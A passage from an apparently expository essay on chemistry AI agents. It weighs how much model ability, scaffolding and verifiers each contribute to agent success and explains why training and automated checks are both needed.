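To reach these figures, they first gave each model short questions about every domain and used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in that domain. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success in the agent runs from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and how detailed the tool descriptions were. The domain and scope of the task accounted for another 30.1%.

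The share of variation a factor explains depends on how much the options being compared differ. In an invented example, two equally common models differ by 40 percentage points in success rate, and two equally common scaffolds differ by 8. If the effects simply add, each factor contributes the square of half its difference, which is 400 for the models and 16 for the scaffolds, so the scaffolds account for about 4% of the total. If one scaffold were replaced with one that succeeds 30 points more often than the other, the scaffolds' share would rise to 36%, even with the same models.

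The two scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared differed only in the format of their tool calls, and neither had a dedicated verifier to reject unsupported claims. The 1.5% therefore shows that this format matters little, but not whether verification would help.

The experiments with agents that started from part of an earlier run are good evidence that extra context is often not enough. But having an earlier run in its history doesn't check what the agent writes next.

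In other comparisons, the surrounding software mattered much more. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 100 software-repair tasks in which changing only the software around the model shifted the success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing only the model shifted it by 2.5 to 5. The three models were presumably closer in ability than the three software set-ups were in design, so this result is no more general than the 1.5% figure. In chemistry, the written expert rules for calculating excited states also improved results with the same base model, although the agent ran more calculations as well.

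Polat and colleagues' results suggest that both sides are partly right. With the verifier, Qwen3-235B made as few formula errors as GPT-5.5 did without any help. For facts in a database, either a better model or a better check could remove nearly all the errors, and the check is available now for models that anyone can download.

Errors of judgement are a stronger reason for training. A verifier can report that an agent's preferred structure has the wrong formula, but one of the agents in *Crucible* received that information and still ranked the structure first. Software could reject such an answer, because a structure with the wrong formula can't be correct. But no simple rule can decide whether an unexpected NMR signal disproves a structure or comes from an impurity, so the agent has to weigh the evidence properly.

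Training doesn't remove the need for checks, though. Chem-R-Faithful improved because a program could detect an invented functional group and withhold part of the reward. Nobody has built a comparable program for unsound reaction mechanisms, and someone would still have to read the bottle's label to check an assumed stock concentration.
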